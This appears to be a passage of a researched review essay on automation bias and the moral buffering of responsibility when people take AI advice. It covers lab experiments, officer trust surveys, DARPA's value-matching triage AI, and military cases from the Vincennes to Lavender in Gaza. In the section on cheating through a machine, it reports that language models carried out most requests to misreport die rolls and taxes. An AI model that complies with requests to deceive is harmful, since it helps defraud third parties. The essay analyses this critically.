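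These results contradict Salatino's less than they appear to. Salatino compared working with an AI to working without one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner and had no group that acted alone. If a loan officer would accept all the responsibility for a mistake she made alone, but accepts only 59 points out of 100 when she has an AI partner, she has still shifted much of it to the machine, though less than she would have shifted to a colleague.

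People also disagreed more about how to divide responsibility when the employee's partner was an AI than when it was a human. In the falsified-finances case, the standard deviation was 23 points with an AI and 11 with a human. The average therefore combines some people who assigned nearly all the responsibility to the employee with others who assigned a good deal of it to the AI. An army might have to worry about the second group even if the average officer took on more responsibility.

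The conflict with Schelble and colleagues is harder to resolve, since both studies compared an AI with a human. The results may differ because an adviser leaves the decision to someone else, whereas Nyilasy's teams were jointly responsible. Nyilasy's participants also judged a mistake that had already been discovered at an imaginary bank, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

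In the *Split-Second Decisions* experiment, cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position. They felt less responsible when working with an AI, but appeared to recalibrate their sense of responsibility when it gave a wrong recommendation. An officer could thus feel little responsibility when he approves a strike and a great deal when an inquiry finds that it killed the wrong people, too late for that feeling to make him check the target.

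### Blame from other people

How responsible someone feels can differ from how much others blame them. The fourth experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues measured both. When the partner was an AI, observers gave the employee 64 points of responsibility, while people who imagined being the employee gave themselves 56. With a human partner, the figures were 55 and 45. The gap between observers' ratings and people's own was about the same in both cases, and the AI partner raised both ratings. This gives some support to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, although Elish was concerned with people who had little control over the system, and it was unclear how much control the loan employees had.

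Many studies of blame are about machines that make the decision themselves. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) asked people to judge an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot deciding whether to strike a terrorist compound. The strike might kill a child, and cancelling it might allow an attack. Such surveys can show how the public might react to a strike, but not how the pilot would feel or how responsibility would be divided if the AI had only given advice.

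Expecting blame could still affect the pilot's behaviour, even if he feels little guilt. An officer who feels guilty but expects his superiors to accept "the system recommended it" has only his conscience to make him check the software's recommendation. An experiment with a single question about responsibility can't distinguish between them, because either might give a middling answer.

### Cheating through a machine

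Experiments on dishonesty measure real behaviour, although the stakes are tiny. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes gained an extra 25 cents by lying. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a program that reported for them.

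| How people produced the reports | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

The dial makes people look especially dishonest because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. Someone who chose a setting at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time, almost the same as the observed figure. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, so the scoring does not account for the effect.

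Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can delegate the task to a machine without spelling out the lie. A person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly deny what she is doing, whereas a person who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program. This seems right, but the vagueness of the instruction appears to matter more than whether a machine receives it. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat on the die rolls more often than humans. In a similar experiment on tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent they intended humans to declare.

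The experiments are less informative about guilt. The researchers asked participants many questions about their moral emotions but could not find a clear interpretation of the answers. Participants may have felt less guilty, or just as guilty and taken the money anyway. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, *Tempted to cheat*, Zoe Rahwan says people have a moral compass but delegation makes it easier to ignore, which is a reasonable reading of the behaviour.

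When delegating, the participants also gave instructions to a machine, whereas a commander using decision-support software receives suggestions from it. The closest military parallel to the participants is an officer who configures the software. If he sets a target-ranking program to favour speed over certainty, he may never have to state how many mistaken deaths he is prepared to accept. He might accept fewer if he had to write down a number.

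Human agents fully complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for complete dishonesty, even though refusing cost them money. Language models from 2023 and 2024 complied with about 60 per cent of such requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. With decision support, a person at the end of the process can still refuse. But software that replaces the analysts who used to prepare the target list also removes people who might have refused earlier.

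### Does feeling less responsible lead to worse decisions?

Several studies have found that people who give a machine more of the responsibility also make more errors when using it. The students Skitka tested made more errors if they agreed that the automated aid had let them off-load responsibility. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a current type of AI. In that study, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some also saw explanations of its recommendations. The explanations had a direct benefit, because people who found the AI more transparent less often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. But the explanations also made people trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice.

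Matschak and colleagues controlled who saw explanations, but not who felt responsible. Boredom with the prices could lead a participant both to hold the AI responsible and to accept whatever it recommended, without the first causing the second. Choosing the wrong price category also has little moral weight.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* examines a choice closer to a moral decision, how to divide money with another person. People who involved an AI gave the recipient less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so those who did may have already intended to keep more money. However, people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, which counts against this explanation. They may have had more guilt to avoid, but the study did not manipulate guilt.

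*Split-Second Decisions* measures both felt responsibility and reliance on the AI, the most relevant combination for this question. With AI support, the military participants more often followed wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and they also felt less responsible. But the details do not fit a simple causal link between the two. Felt responsibility fell especially under high time pressure, yet time pressure did not make participants follow wrong advice more often. If feeling less responsible made them over-rely on the AI, over-reliance should also have increased under time pressure. Time pressure could have had an opposite effect that hid this, for instance by leaving people less time to consider the recommendation.

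No published experiment appears to have shown that a loss of felt responsibility causes worse decisions about lethal force. The nearest causal evidence comes from the older experiments that made people justify their performance. This reduced students' errors but had no significant effect on pilots. But the students may have been careful because they feared embarrassment rather than because they felt more responsible.

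A proper test would give all participants the same advice, some of it wrong, and vary only how responsible they feel. *Who is controlling whom* describes a suitable scenario, used by Tolmeijer and colleagues. A drone that may be carrying a bomb is flying towards a stadium, and an AI proposes where to bring it down. The bomb will probably explode wherever it lands, so an operator must confirm the site or choose another. Researchers could tell half the operators that they are choosing the site and the other half that they are confirming the system's choice, while giving both groups the same map, options and time.

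Some of the proposed sites should be clearly bad, such as a street of houses next to an empty field. If the operators who were "confirming" felt less responsible, looked at the map less and accepted more of the bad sites, that would be good evidence that buffering harms decisions. The researchers would also need to check that the wording had not changed how accurate operators thought the AI was. They would need to ask some operators about responsibility only at the end, in case the question made them more careful.

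## Surveys of trust and trials of ways to improve the use of advice

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed students there and at the Naval War College to learn how officers will treat AI advice. The students are experienced officers, and the American military will draw its generals and admirals from among them.

### What American officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with military officers. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology, then rated nine versions of it from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". The versions differed in platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation and which other country had adopted the technology. Because these features varied at random, comparing average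 ratings shows how much each one affected trust. According to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's summary of the survey for the Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers supplied more than 800 ratings. They were a convenience sample and do not represent the American military as a whole.

| Change in the description | Change in trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths, from the lowest level to the highest | −0.31 |
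| Precision, from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation, from none to international | +0.09 |
| Control, from shared with a human to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Purpose, from strikes to gathering intelligence | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission, from medium to high | +0.05 |

The effect of civilian deaths is equivalent to about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. The platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference.

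The officers' average trust was above the midpoint of the scale for almost every feature Lushenko discusses, although he emphasises their scepticism. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59. Of the averages he reports in the text, only the one for the highest civilian toll (0.47) was below the midpoint.

It is also unclear what the officers meant by trust. Lushenko defines it as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably. But the descriptions told officers how many civilians would die, so a low rating could express disapproval of the result rather than doubt about the machine. One officer distrusted any system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many soldiers. This is a view about the relative value of civilians' and soldiers' lives, and could apply to artillery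 as well as AI.

Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, but its scenario describes a technology that troops use in battle. The results may therefore be more relevant to targeting than his title suggests.

A separate survey at the same colleges varied whether AI would be used for tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine would oversee it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports that trust was lowest when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, 18.8 per cent below a comparison group whose scenario specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. When humans oversaw strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 per cent below the comparison group. Officers gave the most support to tactical AI under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly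 more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace ways of fighting that go against their own preferences.

In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the conjoint survey with a younger group, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed much the same considerations as the American officers he surveyed.

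### Stated trust and actual reliance

In the West Point aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues followed the task with seven questions about trust in AI and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, yet the cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

Trust did not significantly predict following wrong advice among individuals either. The researchers appear to have standardised the trust score. If so, someone one standard deviation more trusting than average had an estimated 1.07 times the usual odds of following a wrong answer. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.35, so a modest relationship remains possible.

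A single score can also combine attitudes that ought to have different effects. Someone deciding whether to accept a label should care about its accuracy, however exciting she finds the technology. More cadets than civilians agreed that AI has many beneficial applications. But cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, while civilians were more likely to agree, by about 27 points.

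An officer answering a survey is also told how precise the machine is, what it is for and how many deaths it will cause. At work he may have only a label, a deadline and a superior waiting for an answer. He might rely on software he distrusts because his unit has no other way to get through the footage, or ignore software he rates highly because he thinks he can see the target himself.

### Matching an AI to a medic's values

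The American research agency DARPA has taken a different approach to trust, by building AI that makes the choices a particular person would make. Its programme In the Moment began with medical triage, the decision about which casualties to treat first. Triage is about saving people, but it resembles a decision to strike in that experts with the same facts can disagree and there is no agreed list of correct answers.

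DARPA (2023) assigned Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure the traits that guide people's decisions, Kitware and Parallax to build AI systems that match those traits, and CACI to test whether people will delegate to those systems.

Researchers measure values with short scenarios that offer a choice of actions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set in which each action is labelled as high or low on a trait such as risk aversion. The researchers chose the traits from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) lists six traits: keeping to protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, utilitarianism and moral desert, which means giving priority to people who seem to deserve it. In one example, an AI set high on moral desert treats a person who tried to stop a thief before it treats the thief.

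Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* explains that, in the matching step, a language model scores each possible action on the same traits. The system can then choose the action whose score is closest to the medic's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medic chose the more deserving patient in eight of ten scenarios, which gives her 0.8 for moral desert. The model scores treating the thief first at 0.1 and treating the other casualty first at 0.9. The second action is only 0.1 away from her score, compared with 0.7 for the first, so the system chooses to treat the other casualty first. For a medic who scored 0.2, it would choose to treat the thief first.

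Matching several traits is harder because they can conflict. If the thief is already receiving treatment, a medic who values both continuing care and moral desert has a reason to choose each patient, and someone has to decide how much each trait counts. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* identifies such conflicts as a problem for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025.

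DARPA hopes to use the closeness of the match as a guide to trust, and Turek (2024) describes a numerical alignment score for this purpose in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) states the main reported result in its title. McVay, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation from CACI, likewise reports that alignment predicts trust and that matching on several traits predicts delegation. Kitware makes the stronger claim that alignment increased both trust and delegation, but it built some of the systems.

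A pilot from the same programme suggests that the effect on trust may be small. For *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, mostly from Reddit. Participants made triage decisions, then saw an AI make the same or the opposite choice in similar cases. When the AI agreed with them, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. But the correlation between agreement and trust was only 0.15 among the Reddit participants and 0.22 among the other participants, so agreement accounted for roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. The trust questions also asked whether the AI decided as the participant would, so some link with agreement was almost guaranteed.

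British trials in October 2025 used a more realistic setting. Langford reports in the UK Defence Journal that participants at Merville Barracks and RAF Brize Norton first answered questions that revealed their priorities, such as saving the most lives or favouring people of a certain affiliation or role. They then reviewed the triage decisions of a "lead medic" in simulated mass-casualty events and said whether they would delegate authority to it. The lead medic was an AI set either to share their priorities or to depart from them, but participants did not learn it was an AI until afterwards. Researchers were still analysing the results when Langford wrote.

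Concealing the AI prevents opinions about machines from affecting the answers, so the trial can show whether people prefer to delegate to someone who shares their values, but not whether they would delegate to something they knew was an AI. The studies of moral advice give reason to expect some difference, since people say they are wary of such advice from machines.

### An adviser that agrees with you

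A second opinion is useful because it sometimes differs from the first, so if people trust an AI because it decides as they do, they will trust it when they have the least to learn from it. When the AI's values are copied from the medic's, its agreement with her on a question of values is no evidence that she is right. It may still make her more confident, just as the random robot's agreement made people more confident in the drone experiments.

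Defenders of matching can reply that In the Moment is mainly about delegation, where similarity is an advantage. A medic with 40 casualties may want the AI to sort 30 of them as she would. That argument works for triage but not for decision support for a strike. The commander in the village is supposed to make the decision himself, and he needs the software to warn him when he is about to make a mistake. If he gives little weight to the family in the house, software matched to him will too.

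A high alignment score is also no evidence that the medic's values are acceptable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded troops are treated. An AI matched to a medic who puts her own side first, regardless of need, would reproduce an unlawful preference, and she might trust the AI more because of the match.

One compromise would be to match the AI to its user's values but have it estimate facts independently. The AI could use the commander's view of how much risk to civilians is tolerable but make its own estimate of how many people are in the house. The commander could then learn from that estimate when it differed from his own. Someone who does not share his values, such as a lawyer, would still need to check them.

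### What a safeguard can cost

Other researchers have tried to change how people use advice by reordering the steps, redesigning the display or training people. A safeguard can easily make people follow bad advice less often if it also makes them follow good advice less often, so tests need to measure both how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

Suppose the analyst is right 70 per cent of the time and the software 80 per cent. In 100 disagreements, the software will be right about 63 times and the analyst about 37. Suppose also that she switches to the software's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements, whoever is right, and that a safeguard cuts this to 40 per cent. She then avoids about 7 bad switches but misses about 13 good ones, so she makes more mistakes. The safeguard is worthwhile only if a bad switch does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a missed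 good one. That may well be true if the bad switch kills a cameraman, which is a reason to add such a safeguard to recommendations to fire but not to recommendations to hold back.

The experiments described below on most of these safeguards (first judgements, numerical confidence, explanations and practice with errors) all used civilians, and none asked participants to decide whether to kill.

### Recording a judgement first

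Asking the analyst to record what she sees before the label appears ensures that she has looked and makes any disagreement obvious. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge defendants in a simulated court with support from a supposed AI. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement.

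The drawback appears in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, which would protect an analyst who was right about the tripod but harm one who was wrong.

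Recording an answer before seeing the advice is also not enough by itself. Everyone in the drone experiments did this, yet they usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first, which may partly explain why they resisted wrong advice. The experiment can't measure this effect because it had no group that saw the advice from the start.

### Showing the AI's confidence

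If the software displayed its confidence in each label, an analyst could tell which labels to doubt, which she cannot do from an average accuracy of 80 per cent. An analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time, for example, would know to accept a label shown with 95 per cent confidence and to keep her own answer over one shown with 60 per cent. This could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because she would decide case by case whether to accept the software's label.

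Experiments have been less encouraging. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), found that confidence scores helped people to trust the AI more when it was likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. They point out that, for accuracy to improve, the person must have knowledge the AI lacks. If an analyst has trouble with the same footage as the software, a low confidence score gives her nothing better to rely on.

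The confidence level an AI displays may also be wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people struggled to notice when an AI's stated confidence did not match its accuracy, and made worse use of its advice as a result. Telling people about the mismatch helped them notice it, but they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

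The closest test on military participants gave a general description of the adviser instead of a number. West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description was no guide to the adviser's accuracy, so the result shows only that officers may respond to a claim about testing, whether or not it is true.

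### Explaining the output

Explanations meant to help people judge an AI's reasoning may instead persuade them to accept its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct, so explanations of this kind reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

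Whether an explanation reduces overreliance on AI depends largely on whether it makes the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants relied on the AI too much when its answers took a lot of effort to check, and explanations reduced this when they saved enough effort. The analyst could quickly compare the video with an outline around the part of the image that the software took for a launch tube, but not with a paragraph about patterns in the training data. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently.

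The triage pilot also tested explanations, which some participants saw automatically, some could reveal with a button and some did not get. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but their estimates suggest that explanations helped more when people disagreed with it. Having no explanation, rather than the button, multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when the AI disagreed with the participant and by about 0.90 when it agreed. Neither the overall effect nor the difference between these two cases was statistically significant. The study also measured only trust, so a higher rating could have meant either better use of the AI or more deference to it.

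### Practice with errors

Seeing the software make mistakes in training should teach people to check it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The sample was too small to establish whether they also followed fewer wrong diagnoses.

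Skitka's student experiment, described earlier, suggests that teaching people about errors can reduce how often they follow wrong advice, but not how often they miss events. Seeing too many errors may also make people give up on the aid, as the Australian cadets said they did. An instructor therefore has to show enough mistakes to teach checking, but not so many that trainees expect a much worse system than the one they will use. The errors should also resemble those of the real system, so that trainees learn what to check. A soldier who has learned that the software confuses tripods with launchers, and not only that "AI makes mistakes", knows to look twice at anything on a tripod.

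Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's courses on AI may have helped its cadets resist wrong advice, but scores for knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed it.

### Allowing more time

More time gives people a chance to move away from the AI's answer after it has influenced them. A designer can make people take that time by adding a delay. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making 199 people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion about a meal: waiting for the suggestion, having to ask for it, or giving their own answer first. Together, these reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, which matters where a commander can order his staff to switch off a delay.

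In two recent experiments comparing human and AI advisers, participants made a decision, received advice and decided again. In the first experiment, only the decisions described as crises had a time limit, so any difference between the two settings could be due to the time limit, the description or both. Participants usually answered faster the second time, and the gain in speed did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers. Response times also don't measure whether people were right to take the advice. The military participants in *Split-Second Decisions* followed wrong recommendations no more often under high time pressure, so a few extra seconds might not help them.

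Extra time may do more good if people spend it on cases where the AI has low confidence. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving people longer on those cases. The extra time, combined with an explanation of why they had it, helped them move away from the AI's answer when it was both unsure and wrong. An operations room could do the same by passing confident labels quickly and spending the time saved on doubtful ones. The method would fail for a tripod that the software labelled "launcher" with 95 per cent confidence, because that label would pass quickly.

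## What is known from military operations

Official inquiries into a few disasters show how people responded to a machine's output in real operations. In 1988 an American warship shot down an airliner although the ship's combat system held data that might have prevented the attack. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft after their software reported missiles that did not exist. These systems predate modern AI. The evidence about newer software, such as Israel's in Gaza, consists mostly of accounts from unnamed officers and official denials.

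### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. About seven minutes later the ship hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

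The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the type of aircraft. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), warships send radio queries to aircraft, whose transponders answer with a code. Flight 655 answered with a civilian code from take-off until the missiles hit. But the sailor responsible for identification had aimed one of his IFF readers at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reader did not follow a moving target automatically. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, which answered with a code that American intelligence associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The sailor announced an F-14, and someone added that label to the large display.

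The second mistake was about altitude. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing steadily to about 13,500 feet, but when it was some 15 nautical miles away, the petty officer who kept the senior officers informed about aircraft began to report that it was descending. Investigators thought that stress might have led him to distort the data to fit the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". They also considered a simpler explanation, that he or his listeners had confused the aircraft's altitude with its range, which was falling.

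The captain's main adviser on air threats did not check the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on this adviser. One officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

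Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his combat system. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude alone would have settled the decision, because an aircraft that had ignored repeated warnings was flying towards a ship already in a gunfight and could have attacked from its actual altitude. If Crowe was right, the crew might still have shot down the airliner even if they had read every number correctly.

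The crew believed a genuine reading from one device but attached it to the wrong aircraft, and they overlooked correct readings from another, so they ignored only part of what the machines showed. The adviser put misplaced trust in his colleagues rather than in the machine. Aegis did not advise anyone that the aircraft was civilian, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew had to combine altitude, code and course themselves, and the large displays that the senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty and Crowe both recommended changing that.

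### The missiles that were not there

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without alerting the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

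The British board of inquiry found several causes besides the crew's trust in the classification. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of IFF. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have led them to recognise a friendly aircraft.

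The board also thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, and the crew's one independent check seemed to confirm the threat. The crew accepted wrong advice, but it is hard to say what better evidence they had. The people who set the criteria and sent the battery into action without its communications over-relied on the software more than the crew did.

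The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to add a human safeguard. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile there, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, which was shot down, killing the pilot.

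Automation bias explains little of that last step, because the officer did not knowingly approve a shot. He took the false track seriously enough to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. The new procedure had formally put a person back in the loop, since nothing could fire without a human command, but this kind of safeguard works only if the person understands which command releases the weapon.

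An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, considers this hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The reprimand fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. In the Navy case, Crist censured by letter the adviser who had not checked the altitude, but Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

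### Why the Patriot crews trusted the software

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the crews' trust to the organisation around them. Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training did not reflect this. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Like the participants in the drone experiments who deferred to a robot giving random advice, they had to judge a machine without knowing how often it was wrong.

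Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing also attributed the problems to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which some of the skills officers needed to track everything in the air had atrophied. This is some evidence from the field that skills decline without practice. However, the skills were factual rather than moral, and the briefing attributed their decline to the focus of the training, not the automation.

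Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot's automatic mode. He is unusually well placed to explain what went wrong, but he also had a reason to see the shootdowns as confirming his prediction. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, agreed that operators had learned to trust the software and needed more control over it. It was more cautious about causes, noting that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

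The panel also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. American batteries carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage, and two hit allied aircraft. Crews that rejected every warning would have spared both aircraft but would not have intercepted any of the missiles.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes, a rate of 18 per cent, which Hawley calls unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,500. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very rare misclassification will account for a large share of the shots. A crew could go through the whole war without seeing the software make a serious mistake, and would have had little reason to doubt it.

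### Opposite errors

| Case | What the machine showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A steady climb and a civilian code | Acted on reports of a descending fighter |
| Tornado | A missile, wrongly | Accepted the classification and fired |
| F/A-18 | A missile, wrongly | Readied the launchers, which fired automatically |

The Vincennes crew might not have shot down the airliner if they had paid more attention to their display, and the Patriot crew might not have shot down the Tornado if they had doubted theirs more. A general instruction to trust or distrust the machine would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Both crews lacked an easy way to check what they believed. The officers on the Vincennes needed the altitude trend on the screen they were already watching, and the Patriot crew needed a working link to someone who knew where the Tornados were.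 In the maze experiments, people likewise over-relied on an AI less when its answers were easier to check.

The crews also shared reasons to shoot that had little to do with software. They expected an attack, had a few minutes at most, and believed they would die if they waited too long. American commanders in the Gulf had told their ships that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The previous year an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and Fogarty listed that attack among the captain's concerns.

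### Target recommendations in Gaza

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged that it uses a system called the Gospel to recommend targets quickly. Its use of a second system, Lavender, is much more disputed. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender. He had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

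The officers told Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants and at one point marked up to 37,000 of them as suspects. They said the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and that the main check was whether the target was a man.

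The military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

Both accounts describe the same basic procedure, in which software organises intelligence about individuals and a person approves the target. They differ over how carefully that person checked, though a written duty to examine each target independently doesn't rule out officers spending 20 seconds on it. The six officers were in a position to know what they did themselves, but their testimony can't establish what was typical across an army. The military could establish that from its own records, and its denial would be much stronger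 if it included them.

If the officers' figures are right, the review they described could hardly have reduced the number of mistakes. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are not militants, and five of those 100 are women. A reviewer who checks only for sex will remove the five women, leaving 995 names that include 95 wrongly marked men. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9.5. Faults in the data or the scoring produced all 100 errors, and the review missed 95 of them, so an inquiry into a particular strike would need to examine both the software and the review.

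The 90 per cent figure also depends on how "militant" was defined. One of Abraham's sources said that the developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they could have counted a name as correct even though the law protected that person from attack.

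The officers may have approved targets quickly for reasons other than trust in the software. They said that their superiors constantly pressed them for more targets, and that the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Commanders had therefore made much of the ethical judgement in advance. An officer who doubted Lavender could still have approved a name in seconds, because his superiors wanted speed and had set the limit on civilian deaths.

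One officer said that he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The first remark is the optimists' argument that software is free of anger, and the second is close to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer. This is one man's recollection, however, and it does not show that he would have refused any of the strikes without the machine.

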